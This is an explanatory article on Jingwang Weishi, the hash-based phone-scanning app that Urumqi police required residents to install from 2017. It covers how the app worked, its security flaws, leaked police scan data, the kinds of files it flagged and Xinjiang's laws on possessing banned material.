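# Jingwang Weishi, the phone-scanning app that police in Xinjiang required residents to install

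## What is Jingwang Weishi, and how were people made to install it?

Jingwang Weishi (净网卫士, "Clean Net Guard") is an Android app that the authorities in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang in north-west China, ordered residents to install from July 2017. It compared the pictures, recordings, videos and documents on a phone with a police list of banned files. It prompted the owner to delete any matches and reported them to a server, along with numbers that identify the phone. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023), an analysis of a leaked police database, found that the app searched 1.2 million phones over nine months of 2017 and 2018, in a city of 3.5 million people.

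Xinjiang is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, and to smaller Turkic Muslim groups such as Kazakhs and Kyrgyz. Riots broke out there in 2009, and attacks in 2013 and 2014 included a mass knifing at a railway station that killed 33 people, as Motherboard's *China Residents Forced To Install Surveillance App* (2018) recounts. In May 2014 the Chinese government began its "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism" in the region, and from 2017 it escalated the campaign into mass detention and pervasive surveillance. Human Rights Watch considers this a case of crimes against humanity, and the UN human rights office wrote in 2022 that it may amount to such crimes.

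Files on phones mattered because regulations in Xinjiang ban multimedia content that officials deem to promote terrorism. Many residents believed the ban also covered ordinary pictures and videos with religious or cultural content, according to BuzzFeed News' *China Is Forcing People To Download An App* (2018).

### How a phone can check for a banned file

The app recognised banned files by their MD5 hashes. MD5 is a public formula that turns the contents of a file of any size into a string of 32 characters. The word "hello" gives 5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592. "Hello", with a capital letter, gives 8b1a9953c4611296a827abf8c47804d7, which has no visible resemblance to the first string.

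Identical copies of a video have the same hash, whatever their file names. An app can therefore look for the video using only its 32-character hash, without carrying a copy. If someone trims a second from the video or compresses it again, the hash changes and the app misses it. A hash also does not reveal which file produced it. Outside researchers took the app apart for the Open Technology Fund, a US-government-funded programme that supports internet freedom, and the fund published their technical report in 2018. The list of hashes was then public, but Motherboard noted that nobody yet knew which files they represented.

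The app also collected device identifiers so that police could tell whose phone a match was on. The IMEI identifies the handset, the IMSI identifies the subscriber on the SIM card, and the MAC address identifies the network hardware. The app also looked up the phone number. Putting a new SIM card into an old phone changes the IMSI and the phone number but not the IMEI or the MAC address, so a server that holds all four can usually still recognise the phone.

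### The order from Tianshan District

On 27 June 2017, two weeks before the app appeared, the authorities in Baoshan, a neighbourhood of Urumqi, told residents and business owners to bring phones, laptops, external drives and memory cards to the local police post by 1 August for "registration and scanning". Radio Free Asia's *Xinjiang Authorities Take Further Steps Towards Total Digital Surveillance* (2017) reports that a neighbourhood committee employee, reached by telephone, confirmed the order and said the same thing was happening across the city. A local police officer also confirmed it. Scanning a city's devices at police posts is slow, and an app shifts most of the work to the owners.

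On 10 July, the government of Tianshan District, in the centre of Urumqi, ordered every Android user in the city to install Jingwang Weishi, regardless of ethnic group. The district said its aim was "city-wide coverage" in clearing out terrorist video and audio, and it described the requirement as "self-surveillance". Radio Free Asia, a US government-funded broadcaster, broke the story in Chinese on 13 July, as The China Project's *Big Brother on a small screen* (2017) noted. Radio Free Asia's *China Orders Xinjiang's Android Users to Install App That Deletes 'Terrorist' Content*, from the same week, is the fullest English account of the order's text.

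Residents got the app by scanning a QR code in the messaging app WeChat. Motherboard describes a WeChat message containing the code that was sent to people in Urumqi. The district also ordered neighbourhood committees and workplaces to post notices, and required the code to be displayed in audiovisual shops, housing compounds, universities and busy public places. "Antiterrorism task-force leaders" had to report back with full statistics. At least some of these orders were carried out. BuzzFeed News later found a photo of a paper flyer with the code, posted in August by a user of the social network Weibo who gave Urumqi as their location.

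The directive, as translated by Radio Free Asia, is inconsistent about who would delete banned files. In one passage the app would delete them automatically, but the district also threatened to pursue "according to law" anyone who declined to delete them, which makes sense only if deletion was up to the owner. The translation was different in an article by the news site Mashable, which makes up most of *East Turkestan* (2017), a page from the Unrepresented Nations and Peoples Organization. In that version, the app would "automatically detect" the files and users would then have to remove them. The Open Technology Fund team's reading of the code supports Mashable's version.

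### Street checks and the threat of ten days' detention

Many accounts say that police would detain people for up to ten days if they did not have the app. That penalty is not in the parts of the directive that Radio Free Asia quoted, where the only threat is against people who keep banned files.

The claim that people could be detained for not having the app seems to go back to a Twitter account called "Images from mainland China", which collects censored news. On 18 July it posted photos of a checkpoint and wrote that a text message had given people ten days to install the app, and that anyone police caught without it would face ten days in detention. Global Voices' *China's Xinjiang Residents Are Being Forced to Install Surveillance Apps* translated the post, and Mashable attributed the threat to "social media users". Later, International Business Times' *China Forces Muslims To Install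 Anti-Terrorist Surveillance App On Phones* credited "local news outlets", Notebookcheck stated the penalty as fact, and Motherboard, citing Mashable, said the penalty was for a different offence, failing to delete the files. None of these reports names anyone police detained for lacking the app. The only evidence for the threat is that one post, but the threat may well have been real, since a local officer could have made it by word of mouth or text message.

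The evidence for the checks themselves is stronger. Besides the checkpoint photos, Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs in China Forced to Install Surveillance App* (2018) reported that local police enforced the rule with spot checks of phones on the street. One Weibo user quoted by BuzzFeed News joked that with the app installed, at least there was no need to worry about street checks anymore. The leaked police files behind The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) include an August 2017 report on residents' complaints that checkpoints had inspected their phones more than three times. Those inspections used a plug-in device, so they show how routine phone checks were in Urumqi, but not that officers were looking for this app.

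The only first-hand story of an installation comes from a Uyghur writer whom BuzzFeed News calls T. He said that in July 2017 a police officer at a petrol station took his wife's phone, went through it and installed an app. When she asked what it was, the officer replied that it was for her own protection and would help police find her if she ran into criminals. T. said she was "in no position to refuse". She believed that the app was Jingwang Weishi. But the officer's description fits Baixing Anquan ("People's safety"), a separate app for sending tips to the police, at least as well. Officers in Xinjiang were also pressing people to use that app at the time. The officer may also have been lying about what he had installed. The story is good evidence that police put apps on people's phones without asking, but weaker evidence that this app was Jingwang Weishi.

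### Did the requirement extend beyond Urumqi?

The only order to install the app that has come to light is Tianshan's, and its wording concerns the city. News reports often describe the app as compulsory for all of Xinjiang. Radio Free Asia wrote in 2018 that the authorities required it of "citizens in Xinjiang", and Motherboard used similar terms, but neither cites an order from any other city or from the regional government.

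Within Urumqi, the app spread beyond Tianshan, the district that issued the order. Tianshan had about 650,000 residents in 2020, so the 1.2 million phones in the leaked scan records cannot all have belonged to people who lived there.

There is one reported case outside Urumqi, and the evidence for it is weak. A Kazakh source told Radio Free Asia that police in Ili, a prefecture in western Xinjiang, were using the app to monitor people and had detained ten Kazakh women over their WeChat conversations. Global Voices retold this as the arrest of ten women soon after they installed the app. The detentions took place on 11 July, one day after the order in Urumqi, and the app that the Open Technology Fund team examined looked for files in the phone's shared storage and did not read chats. Police may have detained the women for what they wrote, but they probably learned of it some other way.

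The leaked database cannot show whether cities other than Urumqi required the app, because it comes mainly from Urumqi's police and would contain little about other cities either way. Human Rights Watch, which has studied those records most closely, writes only that Urumqi police forced local residents to install it. Other cities could have copied the order, which would not be surprising in Xinjiang in 2017, but nobody has produced a document or data showing that they did.

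### Who made it

The Tianshan directive attributes the app to an unnamed "technology company affiliated with the municipal police department", in Radio Free Asia's translation. The app's own files point to Landasoft, a Shanghai company that sells its police data system under the name iTap. Every Android app carries a digital signature and a certificate that gives the signer's name. This app's certificate gives the name "Landa" and is valid from 28 April 2017, about ten weeks before the order. The certificate is weak evidence by itself, since developers issue their own and can enter any name. However, the app also sent its results to a server at bxaq.landaitap.com, an address written into its code, and many of the code's internal labels begin with "com.itap".

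The leaked database also connects the app to Landasoft. The Intercept traced the database to Landasoft's software and found Jingwang Weishi among roughly a dozen apps that appear to be linked to it. Human Rights Watch found scan results in the database in exactly the format that the technical report had described five years earlier. The database is a separate source from the technical report and the first news reports, which are not wholly independent of each other because the Open Technology Fund was then a programme under Radio Free Asia. Landasoft answered neither The Intercept nor Human Rights Watch. It remains unclear what "affiliated" meant in the directive. The Intercept calls Landasoft a private defence company, and a contract with the police would be enough to explain the word.

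The download address also shows where the app came from. It ends in the number 650102000000, which has the form of an official Chinese division code. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Statistics' *统计用区划代码和城乡划分代码编制规则*, a set of rules for compiling such codes, assigns two digits each to the province, the prefecture or city, and the county or district, then three each to the township and the village. Codes down to the district level follow a national standard, in which 65 is Xinjiang, 6501 is Urumqi and 650102 is Tianshan District. The six zeros mean that the code stands for the whole district. The copy that the researchers downloaded in the autumn of 2017 therefore carried the code of the district that had issued the July order. This helps corroborate press accounts of the order, a document that few people outside Xinjiang had seen.

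The app sent this number with every upload, so the server could presumably sort results by the place that had handed out the app. The file that holds the number failed the researchers' signature check, which would fit a system that added a district's code after the app was signed. If so, other districts may have had their own copies.

### Two other products with confusing names

Early reports confused Jingwang Weishi with a parental-control service of the same name from Jiangsu Telecom, a company in a coastal province far from Xinjiang. That service blocks pornographic and phishing sites, reminds families how long they have been online and lets them manage phones remotely. Radio Free Asia treated the service's website as the police app's. Global Voices quoted the service's description in full and warned that the state could abuse the "remote control" feature, and Notebookcheck repeated the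 description. None of these functions turned up in the police app's code. The name is generic enough that two developers could have picked it independently.

The technical report is unclear on the same point. In an appendix, the Open Technology Fund team writes that it got the app from a QR code on "the main JingWang website", and the address it gives is the Jiangsu site's. Perhaps someone had put the police QR code on that site, or perhaps the researchers got the code elsewhere, such as from a photo of a flyer, and took the website address from the press coverage. The report includes no saved copy of the page, so neither explanation can now be confirmed.

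The program the researchers analysed was the police app, whatever the Jiangsu site displayed. The QR code leads to a server that also hosted other apps with "Public Security Bureau" in their names, and the address contains Tianshan's number. Another team, which had obtained version 1.2 of the app before the review began, also gave the researchers a copy. It matched their version 1.3 in code and function.

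Some reports confused Jingwang Weishi with Baixing Anquan, an app that Urumqi police had released in April 2017. Chinese users who took Jingwang Weishi apart that July found the two apps similar, and Mashable reported the resemblance. UNPO's introduction to Mashable's article then merged them into "Jingwang (Citizen Safety)", and *Chinese province with Muslim minority asks citizens to install surveillance app* described Jingwang as a way to report suspicious incidents to the police. The apps were similar because both came from Landasoft, and the "bxaq" in the server's name is short for Baixing Anquan.

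Baixing Anquan was a separate app from Jingwang Weishi, used to collect tips from the public in exchange for rewards. State media said it had more than 147,000 downloads and 30,000 tips in its first three months, according to BuzzFeed News. The copy that the Open Technology Fund team received was 55 megabytes, while Jingwang Weishi was 1.3 megabytes. The team found no sign that Jingwang Weishi ever downloaded Baixing Anquan or replaced itself with it.

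## What did the app do on a phone, and how well did it protect the data?

Most of what outsiders know about how Jingwang Weishi works comes from a technical report that the Open Technology Fund commissioned and published in April 2018. The fund asked the researchers what the app read, where it sent the data, whether it had a backdoor, how it updated itself, how secure it was and what privacy problems it raised. Their answers mainly cover version 1.3, which worked the same way as the slightly older version 1.2.

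### How the researchers examined the app, and who they were

Android apps are installed as compiled code, which is hard for people to read. The researchers used a program called a decompiler to turn this code back into rough source code. Where the decompiler made mistakes, they read a lower-level form of the code instead.

The team also ran the app, mostly in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer. The emulator ran Android 5.1 with a false location and a made-up SIM card, and the team captured all its network traffic. The traffic showed what the app sent, which was a useful check on the decompiled code. They also installed the app on a real phone, a Moto G4, after removing its cameras, microphones and antennas. They kept the phone in an enclosure that blocks radio signals and connected it to the internet through a laptop, by way of servers in other countries. They bought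 the equipment with cash and destroyed it afterwards.

The researchers who wrote the report call themselves only "our research team", and Motherboard corrected its article on the report to say that they were not the fund's staff.

Cure53, a security firm in Berlin, sometimes gets credit for the 2018 report, but probably wrongly. Its *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “BXAQ” 03.2019* (2019) examines Fengcai, an app that border police put on travellers' phones for the length of a search. The study lists Jingwang Weishi among the apps that the fund had already had examined, and links to the 2018 report. The only earlier assessment it describes as Cure53's own is of the app for IJOP, a police system that combines data on Xinjiang's residents. *Chinese Police & CloudPets* (Aranguren, 2019), a set of conference slides by a former Cure53 team leader, lists three reports on Chinese police apps,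 none of them about Jingwang Weishi. Cure53 could have done the work without signing it, but neither document supports the credit, and the 2018 report is best treated as anonymous.

### One scan from start to finish

The app started a scan when the owner opened it. According to the researchers, it also started one when the owner switched back to it from another app. The steps below follow the order of the code.

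1. **Version check.** The app downloaded a small file containing the number of the latest version. If that number was higher than its own, it offered the owner two buttons, one to update and one to close the app. An out-of-date copy therefore did not scan.
2. **Loading the list.** The app came with a built-in list of MD5 hashes, which it copied into a database on the phone the first time it ran. It then asked the server for additions. A new installation typically received some, and later requests from the same installation got an empty reply. The fund gave Motherboard a list of some 47,000 hashes from the app.
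3. **Reading the device identifiers.** The app read the IMEI, the IMSI, the MAC address and the phone number, along with the phone's manufacturer and model.
4. **Searching for files.** It went through every folder in external storage and picked out files whose names ended in one of 19 extensions. Fourteen are audio and video formats, such as MP3, MP4 and AMR. The others are PNG and JPG for pictures, and TXT, HTML and CHM for text.
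5. **Hashing.** For each of these files larger than 10 bytes, the app computed the MD5 hash and stored it on the phone with the file's name, location and size. It also stored a hash of the hash, for which the researchers give no reason. Meanwhile the screen showed a running count and the words 安检中, "security check in progress".
6. **Comparing.** The app compared the stored records with the list.
7. **Writing the results.** It wrote the device identifiers, manufacturer and model to a file called jbxx.txt and the matches to another called files.txt.
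8. **Uploading.** It compressed the two files into one, JWWS.zip, and sent this to the server at bxaq.landaitap.com.
9. **Asking for deletion.** It showed the owner any matches and asked whether to delete the selected "harmful information".

The app wrote the matches to files.txt before it displayed them, so deleting a banned video once the list appeared did not remove the record that the phone had held it.

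The researchers write that files.txt listed each match's name, location, size, hash and the hash of that hash. But the line of code they quote records only the hash, name and size. The code is better evidence than the description, so the server was probably not sent the folder each match was in.

The 19 extensions are a strange selection, given that the Tianshan directive said the app would find e-books and documents. They leave out PDF, Word files and EPUB, the most common e-book format. They include ".jpg" pictures but not ".jpeg" ones. Since the app chose files by extension alone, an owner could have hidden a video from it by renaming "film.mp4" to "film.xyz".

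The screen that listed the matches also had a button that saved a screenshot to the phone's picture gallery. The researchers were not sure what the button was for, but they guessed that it let police who were holding the phone save the list as evidence and send it on by Bluetooth or email. This seems plausible, because a resident would have little reason to want a picture of their own banned files. But the code cannot show who was meant to press the button.

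### What the server received

The app did not upload the contents of any file. Several accounts got this wrong. The fund's own blog post about the report, as quoted by BuzzFeed News, said that users would have "every file stored on their device" sent to an unknown entity. BuzzFeed News itself wrote that the app sent information on every file it found. The app's code saved details of every file it hashed to a database on the phone, but uploaded only the details of files that matched the police list. The server therefore did not receive people's private photos, and it received a photo's name only if the photo was identical to one on the list.

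The app did, however, report phones on which it found nothing. If there were no matches, it sent jbxx.txt without files.txt. Every completed upload therefore showed that a particular handset, with a particular SIM card, had run the app. Together with the district code in each upload, this would have made it easy to produce the statistics that the Tianshan authorities had demanded. Police could also have used the uploads to help find people who had not complied, by comparing the phone numbers with a register of residents, but nothing in the app shows whether they did.

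Jingwang Weishi did not send the phone's location and had no permission to read it. The upload form has two fields called JD and WD, which fit the initials of the Chinese words for longitude and latitude (*jingdu* and *weidu*), but the code always leaves them empty. The lack of location tracking is one more reason to doubt that the officer at the petrol station installed Jingwang Weishi.

The app relied on hashes, so it could recognise only exact copies of files that the list's compilers had judged dangerous. It used no machine learning, and it did not look for faces, flags or Arabic script in pictures or search text for keywords. A newly recorded sermon would pass until the police obtained an identical copy and added its hash to the list. A listed file would match regardless of why someone had it, even if they had received it in a group chat and never opened it.

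### How an outsider could read or falsify the data

The app communicated over HTTP, the unencrypted form of the protocol that web browsers use. Anyone between the phone and the server could therefore read the device identifiers and the names of any matches. That might be the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, another user of the same network with the right software, or an employee of an internet provider. The fund said in the blog post, quoted by Radio Free Asia, that reading the traffic took only "a trivial amount of technical knowledge".

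An outsider could also change the data in transit. The researchers warn that someone could frame an owner by inserting false file records. An attacker could do this by adding a line to files.txt with a hash from the police list, which was easy to get because every copy of the app contained it. The server would then receive a match for a file that had never been on the phone. The upload code that the researchers print includes no password or other proof of origin, so it seems an attacker who knew a phone's identifiers could invent a whole report for it. The team does not describe trying this on the police server. A skilled owner could have used the same weakness to remove a match from their own upload.

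So a match in the police records was weaker evidence than it looked, because an officer could not tell from the contents of the upload whether the match was real or forged. Neither the researchers nor the news reports describe a case of anyone forging one.

False updates were also a danger, but a narrower one than the researchers imply. According to Google's *How app updates work*, Android accepts an update only if its application ID, a unique internal name, matches that of the installed app. The signing certificate must also match, unless the update contains proof that the developer has changed certificates. Jingwang Weishi was signed with the "Landa" certificate, so an attacker without Landasoft's signing key could not have replaced it with a doctored version unless the owner uninstalled the real one first. The researchers write of "unsigned updates", which Motherboard took to mean that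 someone could swap an update for something else undetected. The researchers may have meant that the app itself did not check the file it downloaded, and the code they print contains no such check.

An attacker could get around Android's rule by offering a separate app with Jingwang Weishi's name and icon but a new application ID. The attacker could sign it with a home-made certificate, according to the Android Open Source Project, which publishes the system's source code and documentation. The version check also ran over HTTP, so the attacker could alter the reply to announce a new version and supply this app as the download. Android would treat it as a new app and ask the owner to approve the installation. Many owners would probably have agreed, since the request came from an app that the authorities had ordered them to use.

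In the researchers' copy of version 1.3, the file with the district code failed the signature check. Android's installer also verifies signatures, so it should arguably have refused this copy. Yet the team installed the app on a phone, and residents evidently did too. The researchers do not explain this. They may have used version 1.2 or re-signed version 1.3 themselves, but neither would explain how residents installed the app.

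Adam Lynn, the fund's research director, told Motherboard that the developers had built in no safeguards for users' personal information. That criticism is fair for data sent over the network, but the app did delete jbxx.txt, files.txt and the compressed file from the phone after uploading them.

### Did the app read people's messages?

In July 2017, Mashable reported that the app "keeps a copy of Weibo and WeChat records" and sends them to a server, along with IMEI numbers, SIM card data and Wi-Fi login data. The article, which UNPO reprinted, cites a teardown by users in China for other details but gives no source for this claim. It was correct about the IMEI numbers and SIM card data, but the mention of Wi-Fi login data may be a garbled reference to the MAC address.

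The claim about chats does not fit the code that the Open Technology Fund team examined. By default, Android prevents one app from reading another's private data, as the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains. O'Reilly's *WeChat analysis*, an extract from a handbook on phone forensics, shows that an earlier version of WeChat kept its message database in its own private directory. That version kept images, videos and voice clips in external storage, where Jingwang Weishi could reach them.

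The scan could therefore find a banned video that someone had received over WeChat, if the file's name had one of the 19 extensions, but it could not read typed conversations. The search could in principle pick up a private voice message, but its hash would match only if police already had the same recording on their list. The app also could not read ordinary text messages because it did not request permission to do so, whereas Fengcai requested that permission and copied them all.

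The mistake about Weibo and WeChat may have come from confusion with Baixing Anquan. It may also have come from Jingwang Weishi's own code, where the component that displays a scan's progress is named "WeiboDialogUtils". Someone skimming the code could easily have assumed it handles Weibo data, although it only updates a counter on the screen.

Kazakh residents told Radio Free Asia that the app was linked to the seizure of ten Kazakh women in Ili. That would suggest that the app read chats, but the residents had no evident way of knowing how police had got the women's messages. According to The China Project's summary of the broadcaster's Chinese report, the authorities seized the women over messages in a private WeChat group, a day after they installed the app. Radio Free Asia's English report named one of them as Jamila and quoted a source who said that they were accused of discussing "content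 that shouldn't be discussed".

If the app worked then as it did a few months later, police must have got the conversation another way. A member of the group could have passed it on, an officer could have read it during a phone check, or the company that runs WeChat could have supplied it.

Other rumours about the app are also poorly supported. Global Voices reported a product description, posted by the Twitter account "Images from mainland China", of a tool that could bypass a Windows computer's password and open its hard disk. The tool cannot be a 1.3-megabyte Android app, and sounds more like equipment for searching computers. One Weibo user complained that they could no longer load photos on WeChat after installing the app, but BuzzFeed News concluded that rumours of it blocking other apps or websites appeared to be unfounded.

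### Backdoors, unused permissions and other versions

The researchers found no "obvious covert backdoor", meaning no hidden way for someone to take control of the phone. The app did request permission to start itself whenever the phone was switched on, which could have let it scan the phone without the owner's knowledge. It never used this permission, which the researchers thought might be left over from an earlier version or a related app. Scans therefore happened only when somebody opened the app, so a resident who installed it to get through a checkpoint and then ignored it would have sent the police nothing more.

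A later version could have changed this, because the app checked for a new version each time it started and would not scan until the owner had installed it. An update could also have done much more with the permissions owners had already granted, since an app needs only permission to read external storage and use the internet to upload someone's entire photo collection.

The researchers examined only two versions of the app, both from 2017, and did not have the police server's software. They could not know whether the copies residents installed in July 2017 behaved differently, or what later updates added. They also contacted the server from foreign addresses, and it might have sent a different list to a phone in Urumqi. Scan results in the leaked police database have the format the researchers described, so the app's reporting, at least, seems to have stayed much the same while Urumqi's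 police were using it on a large scale.

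## Which files did it flag, and how often did it find them?

In 2018, outsiders had about 47,000 hashes from Jingwang Weishi but did not know which files they stood for. To identify one, a researcher had to get a copy of a suspected file, hash it and check the list for a match. That might work for a famous video, but not for tens of thousands of clips that may have circulated only in private chats. Cure53 had the same problem in 2019 with Fengcai, the border police's app, although Fengcai's list also gave each file's size. One entry was for a file of about 135 megabytes, which could be a long video, but the size did not show what was in it.

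Human Rights Watch solved part of the puzzle in May 2023, using a police list that had file names next to the hashes.

### The master list

The list was in a previously unreported part of the Urumqi police database that a source leaked to The Intercept in 2019. As of March 2018, it had about 50,000 rows, each with a file's name, size, extension and MD5 hash. Police called the files "violent and terrorist". Human Rights Watch described the files from this information and from police labels, so its descriptions are only as accurate as the names and labels.

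Human Rights Watch connected the data to Jingwang Weishi on two grounds. The hashes matched those that the Open Technology Fund team had taken from the app, and a related table with the same hashes held scan results in the format of the app's uploads, which listed each phone's identifiers and the name, size and type of any matching file. The hashes alone would not have been enough, because Fengcai used them too and could have produced the results, but the format points to Jingwang Weishi. Human Rights Watch does not mention folder names among the results, which fits the app's code.

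The Fengcai list, which the New York Times extracted in 2019, had 73,314 different hashes and included all but 29 of the files on the leaked list. Human Rights Watch concluded that police had one master list for both apps and had added over 21,000 files to it in about a year. (Subtracting 50,000 from 73,314 gives a little over 23,000, but the organisation rounded some of its numbers to protect the source of the leak.) The count of 47,000 from the app fits this growth, since the researchers got their copy in the autumn of 2017.

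The overlap also suggests that the list came from the police rather than from a software company. Jingwang Weishi was Landasoft's product, while the internal name Cure53 printed for Fengcai contains the name of another company, FiberHome. Two companies are unlikely to have compiled nearly identical lists independently.

Of the two apps, only Jingwang Weishi was compulsory for Urumqi's residents, although Radio Free Asia's *Rights group says Xinjiang phone search program targets Uyghurs* (2023) describes both as compulsory.

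### What was on it

Some of the files are as violent as the police label suggests. Human Rights Watch found material showing beheadings and torture, apparently by the Islamic State, Chechen fighters, and Mexican and other drug cartels. The cartel videos are odd to include in a list of terrorist material, since they have no obvious connection to Xinjiang or Islam.

Other files are political, including material involving the World Uyghur Congress, a group run by Uyghur exiles, and the East Turkistan Independence Movement, which the Chinese government labels separatist. The list also includes Uyghur-language broadcasts by Radio Free Asia and *The Gate of Heavenly Peace*, a documentary about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the massacre that ended them, though neither has an evident connection to terrorism.

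The list also includes documentaries on Syrian history and two 2015 episodes of *On the Road* (侣行), a popular Chinese-language travel show, which refer to the Syrian conflict. These files all mention Syrian cities by name. Someone may have picked them by searching for those names, perhaps because some Uyghurs had gone to fight in Syria. This is a guess, because Human Rights Watch does not explain how files got onto the list.

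The last group is ordinary religious and cultural material, such as Quran readings and wedding songs. Human Rights Watch does not say how much of the master list falls into each group. Its percentages cover only the 1,000 or so files that the app found on phones, which may not be typical of the full list. A popular recitation is more likely to be on a phone than an obscure propaganda video, so religious material could well make up a smaller share of the full list than of the files found.

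### Nearly 11 million scans

The results table covers nine months of 2017 and 2018. In that time the app ran nearly 11 million scans on 1.2 million phones. It recorded 11,000 matches, involving over 1,000 different files on about 1,400 phones.

That is an average of about nine scans per phone, though some phones may account for dozens and others for only one. Switching back to the app started a new scan, so a resident who opened it at a checkpoint and briefly left it to answer a message could have produced two scans in a minute. The average therefore doesn't mean that police checked each phone once a month.

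The app found a listed file on roughly one phone in 860, or 0.12% of them. Several things would have kept this rate low:

- Residents had warning. Tianshan District announced what the app would look for, and anyone who was worried could clear out their phone before installing it.
- The app recognised only exact copies, and only in files with one of its 19 extensions.
- The app asked owners to delete any matches. Human Rights Watch does not say which nine months the table covers, so the first scans in July 2017, which might have found the most, may not be in it.
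- The order applied to all ethnic groups, and most people in Urumqi are Han Chinese, who would have had little reason to keep Quran recitations or Uyghur exile broadcasts.

The rate is therefore a poor measure of how many people had ever kept such files. It is better evidence of how many phones police were willing to search without finding anything, since more than 99.8% of the phones searched had no files on the list.

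Human Rights Watch reports a cumulative total of 11,000 matches, or about eight per flagged phone. The published figures do not separate repeated matches of the same file from matches of different files. If the total includes repeats, one video that an owner never deleted could produce eight matches over eight scans, so a typical owner did not necessarily have eight banned files.

Scans found only about 2% of the files on the master list. Most of the roughly 49,000 others may never have circulated in Urumqi, or people may have had versions with different hashes.

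### Were the scans secret?

The app that the Open Technology Fund team examined ran these scans only while it was open and showed its progress on the screen. That does not fit Human Rights Watch's statement that the app ran them "surreptitiously".

A later version could have scanned in the background, and the results may include phones that ran such a version. But background scanning was probably uncommon, because daily scans over nine months would have produced about 270 scans per phone, and the average was nine. That average fits an app that people opened now and then, perhaps often because an officer told them to.

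The word describes the upload more fairly. The researchers don't mention any message telling owners that the app also sent its results to a server. Residents could have guessed that police would get the results, but they couldn't see what the app sent without capturing its network traffic.

### Mostly religious files, but mostly other material on phones

Human Rights Watch reports that more than half of the matched files were common religious material, but only 12% of the flagged phones held any.

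| Type of material | Share of the 1,000 matched files | Share of the 1,400 flagged phones |
|---|---|---|
| Common Islamic religious material | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome material | nearly 9% | nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence, such as urging "jihad" | 4% | 4% |
| Openly political material | not given | 6% |
| Could not be identified | 28% | 48% |

The first column counts each different file once, no matter how many phones it was on. The second counts phones. Suppose one person has a recording of the Quran split into 114 files, one for each chapter, and 100 other people each have the same gruesome clip from a group chat. The religious material then makes up 114 of the 115 files, but it is on only one of the 101 phones.

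Something like this seems to have happened in Urumqi. The percentages imply about 570 religious files on some 170 phones, so those phones had on average at least three different religious files each. Only about 90 violent files were found, but they were on nearly 590 phones, so on average each must have been on several phones. This would fit a few owners having collections of recitations and many having received the same few shocking videos.

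The phone percentages add up to 112% because a phone with both a recitation and a beheading video counts in both rows. The categories for files and phones may differ slightly, since Human Rights Watch describes the files as "violent" and the phones as holding "violent or gruesome" material.

The figures for phones are a better guide to who was at risk than the figures for files, because police question people. Among owners of flagged phones, more than three times as many had identifiable violent material as had identifiable religious material. The 57% figure alone gives a different impression. Having violent material doesn't make these owners terrorists, since people share gruesome videos for many reasons, and some of these videos may have shown Mexican drug gangs.

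However, there are enough unidentified files to change the results substantially. If every phone with an unidentified file had religious material, the religious share of phones could be as high as 60%. If the unidentified files were all violent, the violent share could reach 90%. The identified files are uncertain too. A file with "jihad" in its name might be a call to arms or a sermon on spiritual struggle, which the word can also mean, and a police label would not be a reliable guide to which it was.

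On the lowest reading of the data, about 170 phones were flagged over common religious material. Human Rights Watch says that storing the Quran on a phone "may trigger a police interrogation". The results table is evidence of the first step towards one, a match in police records, but the organisation does not report what happened to the owners of the 1,400 phones.

### The government's case against the files

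Chinese officials argued that such files cause attacks. In May 2014 the State Internet Information Office, the national internet regulator, announced a campaign against terrorist video and audio. Hou and Zhang (2014) reported in *Campaign launched to wipe terrorism off Internet* that, according to the announcement, almost every terrorist in recent attacks had watched or listened to such material. They cited the knife attack at Kunming in south-west China, which killed 29 civilians, and a bombing in Urumqi that killed 43 people. The office called the material "a major instigator" of terrorist acts (Xinhua, *China launches crackdown on online terrorist material*, 2014). Three years later, Tianshan District gave a similar reason for the app, telling residents in a message that it was meant to keep them from "accessing terrorist information" (Global Voices' translation).

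Propaganda videos may well have influenced the attackers, but police who find one on a phone need to know how often its viewers turn violent. That share is probably tiny, even if every attacker had watched the videos, since nearly 600 phones in Urumqi had violent material on them after a public warning to delete it.

The argument also gives no reason to ban a Quran recitation or a travel show. Xinjiang's own 2017 regulation on "de-extremification", reprinted by Human Rights in China (2018), requires officials to distinguish normal religious activity from extremist conduct. Officials might say they banned the recordings because they came from unlicensed publishers, since the regulation also targets "illegal religious propaganda", but that would not explain why police put them on a list of "violent and terrorist" files.

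### The rules on possession

A match could have legal consequences even if the owner had never shared the file, because merely keeping certain material was an offence in Xinjiang. The rules became broader in the years before the app appeared.

In March 2014 the region's high court, prosecutors and police announced that they would punish people for keeping, editing or broadcasting audio or video that incites violence and terrorism. *Xinjiang bans terrorism-themed audiovisual materials* (Gao, 2014) reports that the ban also covered religious extremism and separatism. Residents had one month to delete such files or hand them in without punishment. That December, the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region government (2014) announced a crackdown on using the internet to copy, spread or store "violent and terrorist" information.

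Xinjiang's measures for implementing the national Counter-Terrorism Law took effect on 1 August 2016. Article 49 makes it a crime to illegally possess books, recordings or other items that promote terrorism or extremism. Article 50 covers downloading, storing, copying or viewing such audio, video, pictures, text or web links in cases too minor to be crimes. It refers to Article 80 of the national law for the penalty, which is 10 to 15 days in police detention and a possible fine. A threat of about ten days' detention for keeping banned files would therefore have had a basis in law, whether or not the rumour about people who lacked the app was true.

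The de-extremification regulation followed on 1 April 2017, about three months before the order to install Jingwang Weishi. Article 9 bans downloading, storing, viewing or possessing articles, audio or video with "extremification" content. The regulation defines "extremification" as words and actions, influenced by extremism, that spread radical religious ideas and reject or interfere with normal life. This definition is vague enough to cover much religious speech. Article 46 prescribes correction and "legal education" for minor cases, and the penalties in the counter-terrorism and public-order laws for more serious ones.

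Neither set of rules clearly requires that the owner meant to use the material for anything. Human Rights Watch particularly objects to this, arguing that punishing possession without any intent to harm others severely threatens freedom of belief, privacy and expression.

### Detentions over files

The authorities enforced these rules. In July 2014, courts in seven cities and prefectures, including Urumqi, jailed 32 people in cases over terrorist audio and video, according to Xinhua's *32 jailed for terror audio, video in Xinjiang* (2014). Three received life sentences and the others between four and 15 years. The charges included organising terrorist groups as well as spreading the material, so the penalty for possession alone is unclear from these cases.

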